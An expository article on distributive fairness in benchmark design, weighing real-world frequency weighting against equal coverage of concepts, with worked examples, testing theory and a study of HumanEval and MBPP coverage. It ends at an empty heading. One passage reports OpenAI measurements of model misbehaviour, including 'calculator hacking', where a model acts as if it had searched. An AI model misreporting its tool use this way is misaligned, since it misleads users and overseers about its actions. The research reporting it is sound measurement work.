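# Distributive fairness in benchmark design: real-world frequencies or equal coverage of concepts

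## How a benchmark divides its attention among concepts

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about a hundred critical studies, traces the word to land surveying. Surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface to support a level "bench" for a measuring rod, and measured other heights from that mark. Developers now quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmark scores help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

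An item is one question or task, and its format can vary widely between benchmarks. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of 164 short Python programming problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model's code either passes a set of prepared tests or fails. MMLU, from the same year, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions from many fields of knowledge, and a program checks the model's choices against the answer key. *LangProBe* (2025), a later benchmark that includes both, documents these formats. Each item in either benchmark is scored one or zero, and the simplest overall score is the percentage of ones.

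A concept is a unit of subject matter that items test, such as contract law, the circulation of the blood, or exception handling in Python (the code that runs when an operation fails). No benchmark can test every concept in depth, so its designers choose which concepts to include and, deliberately or not, how many items each one gets. Eriksson and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that no benchmark is neutral and that technical choices are mixed with value judgements. Choosing the number of items per concept involves such a judgement, even though it looks like a clerical matter.

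The debate over distributive fairness in benchmark design is about how much of a benchmark each concept should get. Distributive fairness is fairness in the shares themselves rather than in the procedure that produces them. Some designers want each concept's share to match how often it comes up in practice, and others want equal shares. Still others would give more room to concepts where mistakes do the most harm, or where systems do worst.

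### From item counts to weights

Suppose a benchmark has N items, every item counts the same, and each one tests a single concept. Concept c has n_c items, and a model gets k_c of them right. The overall score S is the number of right answers divided by the number of items:

S = (Σ k_c) / N

where Σ means the sum over all concepts. Multiplying and dividing each term by n_c gives

S = Σ (n_c / N) × (k_c / n_c) = Σ w_c × a_c

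The model's accuracy on concept c is a_c, and the concept's weight, w_c, is the share of the final score that depends on that concept. The weights add up to 1, so the overall score is a weighted average of the accuracies. Whoever chooses the number of items for each concept also sets the weights, even if unintentionally. A concept with no items has a weight of zero, so poor accuracy on it doesn't lower the model's score.

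The way a benchmark divides its items among concepts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a benchmark has 100 Python items, all on either loops or exception handling. Model A gets 90% of the loop items right but only 40% of the exception-handling items, while Model B gets 80% of each. With 90 loop items and 10 exception-handling items, A scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85, and B scores 80. With 50 items of each kind, A scores 65 and B still scores 80.

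A scores 10 percentage points higher than B on loops and 40 points lower on exception handling, so A leads only if loops carry more than four times the weight of exception handling, or more than 80% of the total weight. If A were better on both concepts, it would lead under any weights. Weights can change which model ranks higher only when each model is better on some concept, though they nearly always affect the size of the scores.

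A real item can test several concepts at once. One programming problem may need a variable, a loop and a function, and a model that gets the loop wrong fails the whole item. The score then can't be cleanly divided by concept, so analysts need a convention, such as counting every appearance of a concept or dividing each item equally among its concepts. Different conventions give concepts somewhat different weights.

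The weights follow the item counts by default, but they don't have to. Survey researchers routinely use weights that differ from their sample counts. The core sample of the US National Comorbidity Survey, a large study of psychiatric illness, was 47.5% male, while the male share was 49.1% in the national health survey its researchers used for comparison. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) describes how the researchers gave men's answers more weight to make up the difference. On those figures, each man's answer counted for about 3% more than it otherwise would have. Benchmark designers could likewise calculate the accuracy on each concept and average the results with whatever weights they think right.

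### Two meanings of a representative sample

Designers who want to defend the make-up of a test set often call it representative, a term that has been contentious for more than a century. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute that officials could study a well-chosen part of a population, an "approximate miniature," instead of the whole. Some of the statisticians present thought the idea dangerous. Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount this dispute in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* and find that people still use "representative" to mean quite different things, including typical, proportionate and inclusive.

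In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted the uses of the word "representative" into nine categories, according to Ochsner's (2021) summary in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*. Two of the nine matter most for benchmarks.

A sample is a miniature of a population if its groups have the same relative sizes as the population's groups. For example, if 12% of people live in villages, 12% of the sample should too. A sample has coverage if it includes at least one member of every group in the population, in whatever proportion, so that it shows how varied the population is. A committee with one member from each department has coverage but will rarely be a miniature of the staff.

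The usual example of why proportions matter is the 1936 US presidential election forecast by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine. Some 2.4 million people replied to its survey, and it predicted that Alfred Landon would win with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. Zhao notes that historians disagree about whether the cause was the magazine's mailing lists or the kind of people who replied. On either account, the replies came from the wrong mix of voters, and having so many of them did not correct the error. Similarly, adding another thousand items to the two-concept benchmark above in the same 90/10 ratio would measure both models more precisely but leave A in front.

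A perfect miniature is impossible, however. Ochsner repeats the example of a doll's house, which would have to contain another doll's house to be an exact copy, and so on without end. Even an approximate match can require far more cases than a benchmark has. Matching a population on only eight traits, including sex, marital status, region and income level, can mean filling 57,600 combinations. A small benchmark that follows real-world frequencies therefore tends to lose its rare concepts altogether. In a set of 164 items, the size of HumanEval, a concept that makes up one in a thousand uses in real programs would get 0.16 of an item, which in practice means none.

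Coverage prevents that loss, but it requires only one item per concept, so the 90/10 benchmark already covers both loops and exception handling. Equal coverage, which gives every concept on a list the same share, is a much stronger requirement, and arguing that a test set should be varied is not enough to justify it.

In 2021, people who built AI datasets appealed to coverage far more often than to the miniature. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, read the papers that introduced new datasets at two large conferences that year and recorded how each paper described what its data represented. Of 108 papers in the datasets track of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, 66 (61.1%) used coverage and 15 (13.9%) the miniature. Of 32 papers at ICCV, a computer vision conference, 27 (84.4%) used coverage and 10 (31.3%) the miniature.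 A paper could use more than one notion, so the counts overlap.

These figures record what authors wrote about their data, which may differ from what the data contained, and many of the datasets were used to train models as well as to test them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also suspect that a documentation template recommended by the NeurIPS organisers affected the figures. The template's question about representativeness gives "geographic coverage" as the example. The variety authors had in mind was often of scenes, languages or species, and few of them were dividing a score among concepts.

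Still, the survey's examples show that dataset creators used both ideas. One collection of animal photographs has many pictures of some families and few of others, and its creators kept this imbalance because it "reflects the true distribution of animals in the wild". A collection of digital garments was built to cover the range of designs uniformly. SynthBio, a set of invented biographies, deliberately includes uncommon occupations such as spy. Its creators argued that researchers should be able to test models on a more even population as well as on the world as it is.

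Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then ran an experiment in which the two notions gave different results. They trained simple statistical models on equal-sized samples of US census data from California to predict people's incomes. One sample was a miniature, matched to the population on age, sex and race. Another, designed for coverage, gave people with unusual combinations of traits a higher chance of selection. The miniature led to a lower average error, 0.7915 against 0.8321. The coverage sample did better on a measure of disparity between White and Native American people, 0.164 against 0.240. A lower figure on this measure means that predictions depend less on group membership.

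The samples in that experiment were for training, so it is only indirect evidence about how to compose a test. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured average error on randomly chosen people from the same California data, so the test set was roughly a miniature of that data. Native Americans made up 0.9% of it, so even a large improvement for them could hardly change the average, and a training method that favoured rare groups was likely to look worse.

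### What makes a share fair

Neither notion of a representative sample explains why a concept ought to have a share of a given size. For that, a designer needs some principle of distribution, and the classic starting point is a passage by Aristotle, in *Book 5*, of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle holds that a just distribution is a kind of proportion. Quarrels arise, on this account, when equals receive unequal shares and also when unequals receive equal ones. If two people have merits A and B, and receive shares C and D, the distribution is just when

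A / B = C / D

Someone who put twice as much work into a venture as a partner should get twice as much of the return. The shares should be equal only when the merits are equal.

The equation can't be applied without a measure of merit, and Aristotle says that people do not agree on one. Everyone accepts that awards should be "according to merit" in some sense. But supporters of democracy take merit to be the status of a free person, supporters of oligarchy take it to be wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy take it to be excellence. They can therefore use the same equation and still divide the same goods differently.

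Something similar happens if concepts take the place of people and shares of the score take the place of goods. Suppose that loops occur nine times as often as exception handling in real programs. If frequency is the measure of merit, the fair division is 90/10. This is the standard that Ahasanuzzaman, Adams and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Assessing and Improving the Representativeness of Code Generation Benchmarks Using Knowledge Units*, where an appropriate share is one that fits real usage. If what matters is only that a competent programmer must know the concept, loops and exception handling are equals, and the fair division is 50/50. Both divisions are proportional in Aristotle's sense. (Whether a concept is the kind of thing that can have a claim to a fair share at all is a separate difficulty.)

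Social psychologists later studied which rules people follow when they divide things, rather than what justice is. In 1975 Morton Deutsch set out three. Under equity, people receive in proportion to what they contribute, which is close to Aristotle's idea. Under equality, everyone receives the same. Under need, those who lack most receive most. Deutsch did not think any single rule was correct everywhere. He expected groups to favour equity when their main aim is productivity, equality when it is good relations, and need when it is their members' welfare.

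Each rule suggests a way to compose a benchmark. Equity suggests proportional coverage, in which a concept's share equals its frequency in practice, with frequency standing in for contribution. Equality suggests equal coverage. Need is harder to translate, since a concept needs nothing, although the people who depend on a system's grasp of it do. One reading is to judge a model by the concept on which it does worst. That has a relative in political philosophy: John Rawls's difference principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains it, permits departures from strict equality that benefit the least advantaged. Applied to the two invented models, the rules give these results:

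| Rule | Basis for a concept's weight | Loops / exception handling | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Frequency in real programs | 90 / 10 | 85 | 80 |
| Equality | A place on the list | 50 / 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Need | The model's weakest concept | Weakest concept only | 40 | 80 |

Need can also be interpreted as harm, with each concept weighted by the damage its failures do. If the 90/10 frequencies stay the same and a failure in exception handling does h times as much damage as a failure in a loop, A's expected damage per hundred uses is 9 + 6h and B's is 18 + 2h. B becomes the safer choice once h exceeds 2.25, so a fairly small difference in harm is enough to reverse the ranking based on frequencies alone, which put A first.

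Model A is the better choice for someone who wants the most right answers over an ordinary day's programming, but the worse choice for someone who needs a model that is reliable on every concept. Both have to rely on the same published score, which is usually a single number. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide whether a concept's weight in that number should depend on how often people use it, its place among the things a competent system ought to know, or the consequences for people when the system gets it wrong.

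## The case for matching real-world frequencies

People usually read a benchmark score to learn how well a model will do the work they plan to give it. Proportional coverage, where each concept's share of the benchmark matches its frequency in practice, is the only rule that makes the score a sound estimate of how often any given model will succeed in use.

### The unbiased-estimate argument

Suppose that a fraction p_c of users' requests concern concept c, and that the model gets a fraction a_c of those requests right. The users' overall success rate, U, is then

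U = Σ p_c × a_c

The expected score of a benchmark with weights w_c is Σ w_c × a_c, where "expected" means the average over all the sets of items that the designers could have drawn. Subtracting U from the expected score gives the bias:

Bias = Σ (w_c − p_c) × a_c

When every w_c equals p_c, each term is zero and the score is unbiased. It may still be too high or too low by chance, but the errors average out. No other weights guarantee an unbiased score. Weights add up to 1, so if any is wrong, at least one concept has too much weight, and a model that gets only that concept right will score higher than its users' success rate.

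The wrong weights still produce an accurate score for a model that is equally good at every concept tested, such as Model B in the earlier example. Model A scores 90% on loops and 40% on exception handling. If real use is 90% loops and 10% exception handling, its score should be 85%, but equal weights give it 65%.

The error is at most the share of the weight that is misplaced multiplied by the gap between the model's accuracies on its best and worst concepts. Equal weights move 40% of the total from loops to exception handling, and Model A's gap is 50 points, so the limit is 20 points, which is exactly how far A's score falls. Small mistakes about frequencies therefore have little effect on scores. If 5% of the weight is misplaced and a model's accuracies span 20 points, its score is off by at most one point.

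With proportional coverage, designers also don't have to rank concepts by importance, because they can count what users ask for. People can dispute whether frequency is a good guide to importance, but they can at least check the counts.

### From a score to a decision

Correct weights are not enough if the items within a concept are unlike real cases. Exception handling in working software may mean recovering from a dropped network connection halfway through a payment. If the benchmark's items are all ten-line functions that divide by zero, the accuracy on them is not the a_c in the equation for U. The designers also need to know the frequencies, and those frequencies have to stay fairly stable for as long as people rely on the score. (They must also decide whose practice to count.)

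Validity theory, a body of work in psychology and educational research, examines when a test score justifies a conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies it to machine learning. The paper treats a score as a measurement that supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, which researchers should state and check against evidence.

The first step, called generalisation, goes from the score on these items to the expected performance on new cases from the same population. It is sufficient that the items are independent of the model, so developers can't have trained on them, that they are independent draws from a single distribution, and that there are enough of them. A random sample from a population can also serve in place of independent draws. If the population is the requests users will make, a random sample of them has proportional coverage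 on average.

Someone choosing a model usually needs more than this. Freiesleben and Zezulka add a step from one benchmark to related ones, which requires evidence that performance holds up across them, and a step from benchmarks to a general task such as "image classification", which requires an argument that the items capture the task. Before anyone acts on the score, the rule for acting must also reflect the costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful wider effects. The first two steps matter less to a company that tests on a sample of its own requests, because it is testing the population it cares about. The sample doesn't help with costs and benefits, because a success rate counts every failure the same.

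Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that scores on ImageNet, a well-known image classification benchmark, are much better evidence about which model is better than about how often a model will be wrong. The ImageNet challenge has 1,000 classes with roughly 100 evaluation images each. Its creators included 90 breeds of dog to make the test harder, so dog breeds account for about 9% of the score for reasons unrelated to how often anyone needs to identify them. When other researchers built a new test set using the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same.

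This somewhat weakens the case for proportional coverage. A reader who only wants to pick the better of two models may get the right answer even from a benchmark with the wrong mix of concepts. Relying on such a benchmark is safe when one model is better at nearly everything, as newer image classifiers often were, but not for pairs like A and B, where each model is better at some concepts.

### Representative design and operational profiles

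The psychologist Egon Brunswik made a similar argument in the 1940s and 1950s. He observed that experimenters sampled people carefully but then put all of them through the same few artificial situations. To learn how perception or judgement works in everyday life, he argued, they would also have to sample situations, with the frequencies and combinations that occur there. He called this representative design.

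In a study published in 1944, Brunswik had one student interrupted at random moments over several weeks of ordinary life. Each time, the student estimated the size of whatever she was looking at, and her estimates matched the measured sizes very closely. Experiments usually test many participants in a few situations, but this one tested one participant in many situations. A benchmark similarly tests a few models on many items, and the conclusion depends on how the designers sampled those items.

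A drawback of representative design is loss of control. In real programs, exception handling may appear mostly in long files. If a model does badly on a representative sample of it, the designers can't easily tell whether the exceptions or the length caused the errors.

Software engineers arrived at the same idea for practical reasons. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out the method in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile is a list of the operations that a program performs, with the probability of each. Musa built it in stages, first identifying the types of customer, then the types of user within each, the modes in which they run the system, the functions they need and finally the operations. Testers then run each operation about as often as users will. If 60% of the requests to a telephone exchange are for local calls,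 about 60% of the tests are for local calls too. Even if a deadline cuts testing short, the operations people use most will have had the most tests.

Musa's aim differed partly from a benchmark designer's. Testers fix the faults they find, and fixing a fault in a common operation prevents more failures than fixing one in a rare operation, whereas a benchmark only measures. But Musa also wanted to measure how reliable a program would be in use, and the reasoning for that is the same as in the equation for U.

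Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explained why measuring reliability and finding faults call for different tests. Strange inputs are good for provoking failures, but only tests that mimic typical use can justify confidence in a program's daily performance. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million such tests without a failure. One successful test in each of 100 categories supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. By that standard, a benchmark of a few hundred items can distinguish a 70% success rate from an 80% one, but it can't show that a model is highly reliable.

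### The dispute over partition testing

Hamlet and Taylor wrote during a long argument among software testers over partition testing and random testing. In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups, or subdomains, and tests some from each. In random testing, the tester draws from all the inputs without regard to groups. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the argument to two textbooks from the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

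In simulations published in 1984, Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos found that partition testing was only slightly better than random testing at finding failures, even though it uses knowledge about the program and covers every feature. Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions of that model and found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Partition testing did clearly better only in other models, in which the subdomains isolated areas where failures were likely.

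Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, then showed mathematically that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, depending on where the failures are, but is never worse if all subdomains are the same size and get the same number of tests. Subdomains are seldom the same size. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, removed that restriction by showing that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, if the tester allocates tests in proportion to the size of each subdomain.

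The proof is short. Let s_i be the fraction of all inputs that are in subdomain i, f_i the fraction of those inputs that cause a failure, and n the number of tests. The chance that each method finds no failure at all is

Random: (1 − Σ s_i × f_i)^n

Proportional: Π (1 − f_i)^(n × s_i)

where Π means the product over all subdomains. Taking the nth root of both turns the first into a weighted arithmetic mean of the success rates, 1 − f_i, and the second into a weighted geometric mean of them. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so the proportional method is never more likely to miss. The two are equal when every subdomain has the same failure rate. Chen and Yu later proved that proportional allocation is the only kind with this guarantee for every program.

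"Size" in these theorems means the number of possible inputs, not how often people use them. But the same proof applies to proportional coverage if s_i is instead the frequency of a concept in real use and the random tests are a random sample of real use.

Take ten tests of a system for which loops make up 90% of use and exception handling 10%. In one scenario the system fails on 2% of loop cases and 30% of exception-handling cases. In the other it fails on 10% of loop cases and never on exceptions. The chances of finding at least one failure are:

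| How the ten tests are chosen | Failures mostly in exception handling | Failures only in loops |
|---|---|---|
| At random from real use | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| Nine on loops, one on exceptions | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| Five on each | 84.8% | 41.0% |

Proportional allocation is slightly better than random testing in both columns. Equal allocation is far better in one and far worse in the other, so it is a good choice only if the tester has some reason to suspect a problem with the rare concept.

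Chen and colleagues deny ever having claimed that proportional allocation is the best way to test. They describe it as a conservative choice for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are. When exact proportions would require fractions of a test, their procedure starts with one test in every subdomain and adds each further test to whichever subdomain has the lowest sampling rate so far. If the tester knows something about where the failures are, other allocations can be better. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997) proved in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* that moving tests from less to more failure-prone subdomains never lowers the chance of finding a failure, and that the tester needs to know only the order of the failure rates, not their values.

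These results are about catching at least one failure, which is not the purpose of most benchmarks. A parallel result from survey statistics applies to estimating a success rate. Fixing each concept's share of the items in advance gives a more precise estimate than leaving the shares to chance, unless accuracy is the same on every concept. For Model A and 100 items, the typical error of the score is about 3.6 points if the items are a random sample of real use, and about 3.2 points with exactly 90 loop items and 10 exception-handling items. This improvement is modest, and the main benefit of proportional coverage is still that it removes bias.

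### Benchmarks built from real requests

Designers had no good record of what people asked AI models to do until chatbots came into wide use. In 2024 Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues released WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. They chose challenging tasks, so the benchmark doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. MixEval, which Jinjie Ni and colleagues released the same year, took queries from the web and matched them with similar questions from existing benchmarks. This gave it a realistic mix of topics along with answer keys. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers.

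The term "real-world" can refer to the form of a benchmark's tasks rather than the frequency of the concepts they test. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives models design diagrams along with written requirements, to resemble industrial programming. Its 61 code repositories come from 20 popular topics and four size bands, but the designers did not try to match how often each programming concept occurs in practice.

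Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to match real-world frequencies in *RealClawBench*. They used one organisation's logs of OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model edit files and run commands, starting with 76,155 sessions in which the model used tools and ending with 281 tasks. They gave common categories shares in line with their frequency, and rare ones a guaranteed minimum so that they could still examine them. To correct for that minimum, they define a second score that multiplies each category's pass rate by its frequency in the logs, which is the formula for U. Their main leaderboard uses the plain average.

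They checked the match with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Between the final tasks and the original sessions, it was 0.0294 for task type and at most 0.0448 for the other features they measured, such as the number of tool calls. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.0294 means that at most about 20% of the weight would have to move between task types to make the two distributions identical. The top model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed between 58.7% and 70.1% of tasks depending on the type, so the mismatch could have shifted its overall score of 65.8% by at most about 2.3 points. Its 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 is less secure, since the same mismatch could change that lead by up to 1.7 points.

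In the published results, weighting the five task types equally instead of proportionally changes none of the 14 models' scores by more than 1.5 points. Weighting 31 narrower subtasks equally changes them by up to 2.9 points, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from 60.1% to 63.0%. These changes are small compared with the 23 points between the best and worst models, but large enough to reorder models with similar scores.

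RealClawBench less clearly meets the condition that items must resemble real cases. Lv and colleagues dropped tasks that needed subjective judgement, and they acknowledge that tasks relying on private services or unstable outside resources were more likely to be dropped or simplified. Fewer than 0.4% of the sessions became tasks. These tasks can have the right mix of types and still be easier or tidier than the sessions they represent. The frequencies were fairly stable, however. A later batch of 11,638 sessions diverged from the first by no more than 0.0217 after cleaning.

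A direct test of matching compares a forecast with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe such a test at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a uniform random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers measured how often each kind occurred in real traffic. They measured failure rates for kinds of behaviour rather than success rates over concepts, but the sampling logic is the same.

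OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts from a random sample of requests with forecasts from "challenging prompts", real requests that OpenAI had picked because earlier models responded badly to them. For 13 kinds of misbehaviour, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods gave a forecast. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. The median error across all of OpenAI's forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

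For GPT-5.4, however, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the results, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates did stay about the same. The researchers also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

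Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to generating the replies under different conditions from those of the live service. They suspect the main cause was running the model through a different software pipeline from the one that handles real traffic. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The mix of conversations was therefore close to right. Old frequencies also increased the error, which averaged a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent traffic.

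### Near-duplicates and easy cases

Real requests are repetitive, so a faithful sample of them will be too. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, found this at the technology company T-Tech, where they built a benchmark from about 100,000 monthly requests to an internal AI platform. Many requests came from software that fills in a fixed template, so they differed only in a name or a number. A random sample matched the real traffic almost perfectly but was full of near-copies. Methods that selected for variety badly distorted the mix of services that the requests came from.

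Their solution was to group requests by template and choose varied examples from each group, with the number of items in proportion to the square root of the group's size. A template with 10,000 requests then gets ten times as many items as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many. The results were:

| Sampling method | Variety of requests (higher is more varied) | Distance from real mix of services | Distance from real mix of task types |
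|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Variety first | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

Tsymboi and colleagues say that their method improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness, but the distance for services rose from 0.001 to 0.281. The method trades some representativeness for coverage, which is probably sensible for a company that also wants its model to handle new applications.

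Near-duplicates waste items but don't bias the score. If 40 of 100 items come from one template and a model always gets them all right or all wrong, 39 of them add no information. But the template also accounts for 40% of what users ask, so a model that fails on it will fail on 40% of their requests. The designers could keep one of the 40 items, give it 40% of the weight and replace the other 39 with items that test something else. The objection is a good reason not to copy real frequencies in the item counts, but it doesn't weaken the case for using them as weights.

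The other common complaint is that frequent cases tend to be easy, so they hide failures on the hard ones. Suppose that 95% of requests are easy and two models both get 99% of them right. On the remaining 5%, one model succeeds 60% of the time and the other 20%. Their overall scores are about 97% and 95%, which look nearly the same even though one model succeeds three times as often on hard requests.

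A defender of proportional coverage can reply that users will in fact see a difference of only two points. The scores look closer than they should partly because people quote success rates. The failure rates are 2.95% and 4.95%, so users of the second model will meet about two-thirds more failures. Publishing failure rates, and separate results for hard requests, would show this difference without changing any weights.

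That reply works for failures that are common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. To find such failures, designers have to include items that are far more common in the test than in real use.

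## The study that applied distributive fairness to code benchmarks

Designers who want proportional coverage need a list of concepts and a sample of real-world practice in which to count them. In January 2026, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues produced both for Python and used them to judge HumanEval and MBPP, two of the best-known code benchmarks. They then added tasks to bring each benchmark closer to real-world practice and tested seven models on the expanded benchmarks.

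### Twenty knowledge units

The concepts in the study are "knowledge units", cohesive sets of key capabilities that the building blocks of a programming language offer. The concurrency unit, for example, covers several ways to make a program do more than one thing at a time.

In earlier work on the Java language, the researchers took their units from professional certification exams. For Python, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to list the units, and kept asking for more until the answers began to repeat. They removed entries about third-party software, which left 20 units. They found that the list covered every topic in the syllabuses of four Python certification exams, plus a few extras such as generators (functions that produce values one at a time) and closures (functions that remember variables from the code around them).

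The same model counted how many times each capability appeared in a piece of code. For example, a file that starts one thread, defines two asynchronous functions and runs one task through Python's `concurrent.futures` module has four instances of concurrency. Two authors labelled the HumanEval solutions and 200 project files by hand, and the model's accuracy against their labels was 93%.

That is reassuring for common units but not for rare ones. Closures account for 0.05% of instances in real projects, so a detector could miss most of them and lose very little overall accuracy. The counts also depend on how the units are defined. Python's `@staticmethod` marker, for instance, is listed as a capability of both object-oriented programming and decorators.

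The researchers based the reference distribution on 30 projects from a hand-checked list of serious software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects contained 7,573 Python files. Whether benchmarks should copy the practice in such projects is disputed. The researchers calculated each unit's share of all instances in each project, then took the median across the 30. For the benchmarks, they counted units in the human-written solutions. MBPP is much larger than HumanEval, with 974 short problems, most of them described in a single sentence.

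### What the two benchmarks leave out

Ten of the 20 units appear in neither benchmark, and the same ten are missing from both. These are some of the published shares, as percentages of all instances:

| Knowledge unit | Real projects (median) | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 29.06 | 40.21 | 36.89 |
| Variables | 21.89 | 26.30 | 26.35 |
| Functions | 10.73 | 4.02 | 18.14 |
| Object-oriented programming | 8.17 | 0 | 0 |
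| Exception handling | 4.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Networking | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Data structures | 1.20 | 4.55 | 2.83 |
| Concurrency | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Closures | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The most serious omission is object-oriented programming, in which programmers define classes, which are templates for objects that combine data with the functions that act on it. It is the fifth most common unit in real projects, ahead of loops, yet a model that can't write a class could still get full marks on both benchmarks. Exception handling is nearly as neglected, since its share of HumanEval is about one-fortieth of its share of real projects.

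Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues also count generators and context managers (which open and close resources such as files safely) among the fundamental units that the benchmarks lack. Their own standard of fairness, that a benchmark should match the shares in real projects, gives this complaint little support. By that standard, a benchmark of HumanEval's size (164 items) would have about 14 items on object-oriented programming and about seven on exception handling, but only 0.7 of an item on concurrency, 0.4 on context managers and 0.2 on generators. Objecting to the absence of generators from a set this small therefore means asking for coverage of concepts regardless of their frequency. The study treats missing concepts and disproportionate shares as one problem, but they need different remedies.

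### The Jensen-Shannon distance

To put a single number on the mismatch, the authors used the Jensen-Shannon distance. It is the square root of the divergence that the designers of RealClawBench used, and it also runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Let p be a unit's share in practice, q its share in the benchmark, and m the average of the two. The distance is

D = √( ½ Σ p × log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q / m) )

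where each sum runs over all 20 units and a term with a share of zero counts as zero. RealClawBench's divergence of 0.0294 for task types corresponds to a distance of about 0.17.

The medians for real projects add up to 97.58%, so they have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Object-oriented programming then has p = 0.0837 in real projects and q = 0 in HumanEval. Since m is half of p, the logarithm is log₂(2) = 1, and the unit adds ½ × 0.0837 = 0.0419 to the divergence. Operators, with p = 0.298 and q = 0.402, have a wider gap in percentage points but add only 0.0056. The measure is much more sensitive to a missing unit than to one that is too common.

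The divergence over all 20 units is 0.113. Its square root is 0.337, and rounding could explain the difference from the published distance of 0.335. Most of the divergence between HumanEval and practice comes from object-oriented programming (37%), exception handling (16%) and functions (11%). The other nine missing units together contribute 20%.

Two invented benchmarks help show which allocations score well on the distance measure. One gives all 20 units equal shares. The other leaves out the ten rarest units and weights the rest in proportion to their shares in practice. In the table below, the distances for the four real benchmarks are as published, and the other figures are calculated from the published shares. The last column gives the percentage of the weight that would have to move between units for the benchmark to match practice exactly.

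| Benchmark | Units present | Distance from practice | Misplaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 10 | 0.335 | 24% |
| MBPP | 10 | 0.319 | 21% |
| HumanEval with added tasks | 20 | 0.118 | 8% |
| MBPP with added tasks | 20 | 0.122 | 9% |
| Equal shares (invented) | 20 | 0.58 | 57% |
| Ten rarest units left out (invented) | 10 | 0.14 | 4% |

Equal coverage scores far worse than HumanEval, even though it includes everything HumanEval lacks. This doesn't count against equal coverage, because the distance is measured from real-world frequencies, so any other standard scores worse by construction. A designer who wanted equal shares would measure the distance from those instead.

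The last row is more awkward for the study, whose own standard ought to judge this benchmark well. The benchmark has no items on ten units, including files, databases and concurrency, which is as many gaps as HumanEval has. Yet the benchmark's distance is 59% lower than HumanEval's, close to the 65% reduction the study achieved by adding tasks. This is because the ten missing units account for only 3.6% of instances in real projects. A low distance therefore can't show that a benchmark covers the language.

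The misplaced weight is easier to interpret because it sets an upper limit on the error in a model's score. For HumanEval, the error could reach 24 points if a model solved every problem in some units and none in others, but only about 5 points if its accuracy differed by 20 points between its best and worst units.

### Lorenz curves and the Gini index

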